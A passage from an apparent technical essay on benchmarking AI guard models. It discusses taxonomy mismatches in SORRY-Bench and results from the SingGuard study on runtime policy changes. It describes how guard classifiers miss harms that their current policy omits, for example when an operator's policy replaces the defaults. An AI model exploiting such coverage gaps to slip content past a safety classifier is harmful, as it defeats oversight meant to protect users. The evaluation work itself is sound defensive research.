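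SORRY-Bench's kinds of deception fall into two categories or none. "Illegal misconduct" also includes terrorism, malware and crimes against animals, so a good score for it is weak evidence of good performance on fraud. About a third of SORRY-Bench's categories, including fake news and unqualified medical advice, have no counterpart.

The comparison doesn't count predictions outside the six harms. If Llama Guard 3 flags an identity theft request only as a privacy violation, that presumably counts as a miss. Excluding other categories is reasonable for a tool built around those six harms, but the scores don't measure how well each product covers its own taxonomy.

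Suppose a combined benchmark has categories for phishing, investment fraud and identity theft but nothing for the other 20 fraud requests. The children-only system from the earlier example catches 72 listed cases, and adding a fraud score catches 14 residual ones too. If neither version flags harmless requests, the results depend on what the benchmark does with the 20:

| Treatment of the 20 | Recall, children only | Recall, with fraud score | Precision, children only | Precision, with fraud score |
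|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as fraud | 72% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Drop | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Count as safe | 90% | 90% | 100% | 84% |

Dropping the unmapped requests hides the fraud score's advantage, and counting them as safe makes that advantage look like a fault. Mapping each category to the closest broad one avoids both problems. For example, false advertising could map to "fraud" even if no subcategory matches. Shieldstral's two taxonomies similarly have no exactly matching leaves but cover many of the same harms. Anyone publishing a combined benchmark should also list the categories it drops and the number of test items in each.

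### Changing the policy text

A guard model that reads its policy at run time seems to make revision easy, since the operator can add romance scams to the policy without retraining the model. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) trained such a model for text and images by showing it the same content under different rules. Some rule changes reclassified unsafe content as safe, and others did the reverse.

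The model judges content only against the current policy, so it may label harmful content as safe if the policy doesn't cover that harm. In the published prompt template, an operator's policy replaces the default one. An operator that entered only a new rule about romance scams would remove the default rules on weapons, self-harm and everything else. Similarly, a policy that lists four kinds of fraud without defining fraud in general doesn't cover fake invoices if they aren't one of the four.

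Bai and colleagues tested four kinds of policy change, with 500 examples of each. The table compares Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, with the version of SingGuard that reasons through every rule.

| Policy change | Right answer | Accuracy, Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy, SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new rule covers content that was already unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| New rules don't apply to safe content | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
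| No remaining rule covers content that was unsafe | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| A new rule covers content that was safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |

SingGuard was much better than the general model at enforcing new rules, but it still missed 43% of the content that a new rule had made unsafe. Its faster version, which takes 0.4 seconds per item instead of 7.3, missed 46%. Bai and colleagues report these results by type of change, not by kind of harm, so an operator can't tell from them how well a new fraud rule would work.

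A new rule can also affect how a model applies the old ones. For example, a long definition of romance scams could change the verdict on a phishing request unless the rules are kept separate. Bai and colleagues found that checking each category's rules separately was more reliable than putting them all in one prompt, and Liao and colleagues found a similar result for the 57 rules of the Model Spec. For policies with many rules, SingGuard has an option that keeps the rules from influencing one another while the model processes the content only once.

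The operator should therefore retest every broad category after each edit, including those whose text stayed the same, and each test should include residual cases and harmless requests. Comparing the old and new verdicts request by request is more informative than comparing totals, because if an edit catches eight more romance scams but misses eight phishing requests that were caught before, fraud recall stays the same.
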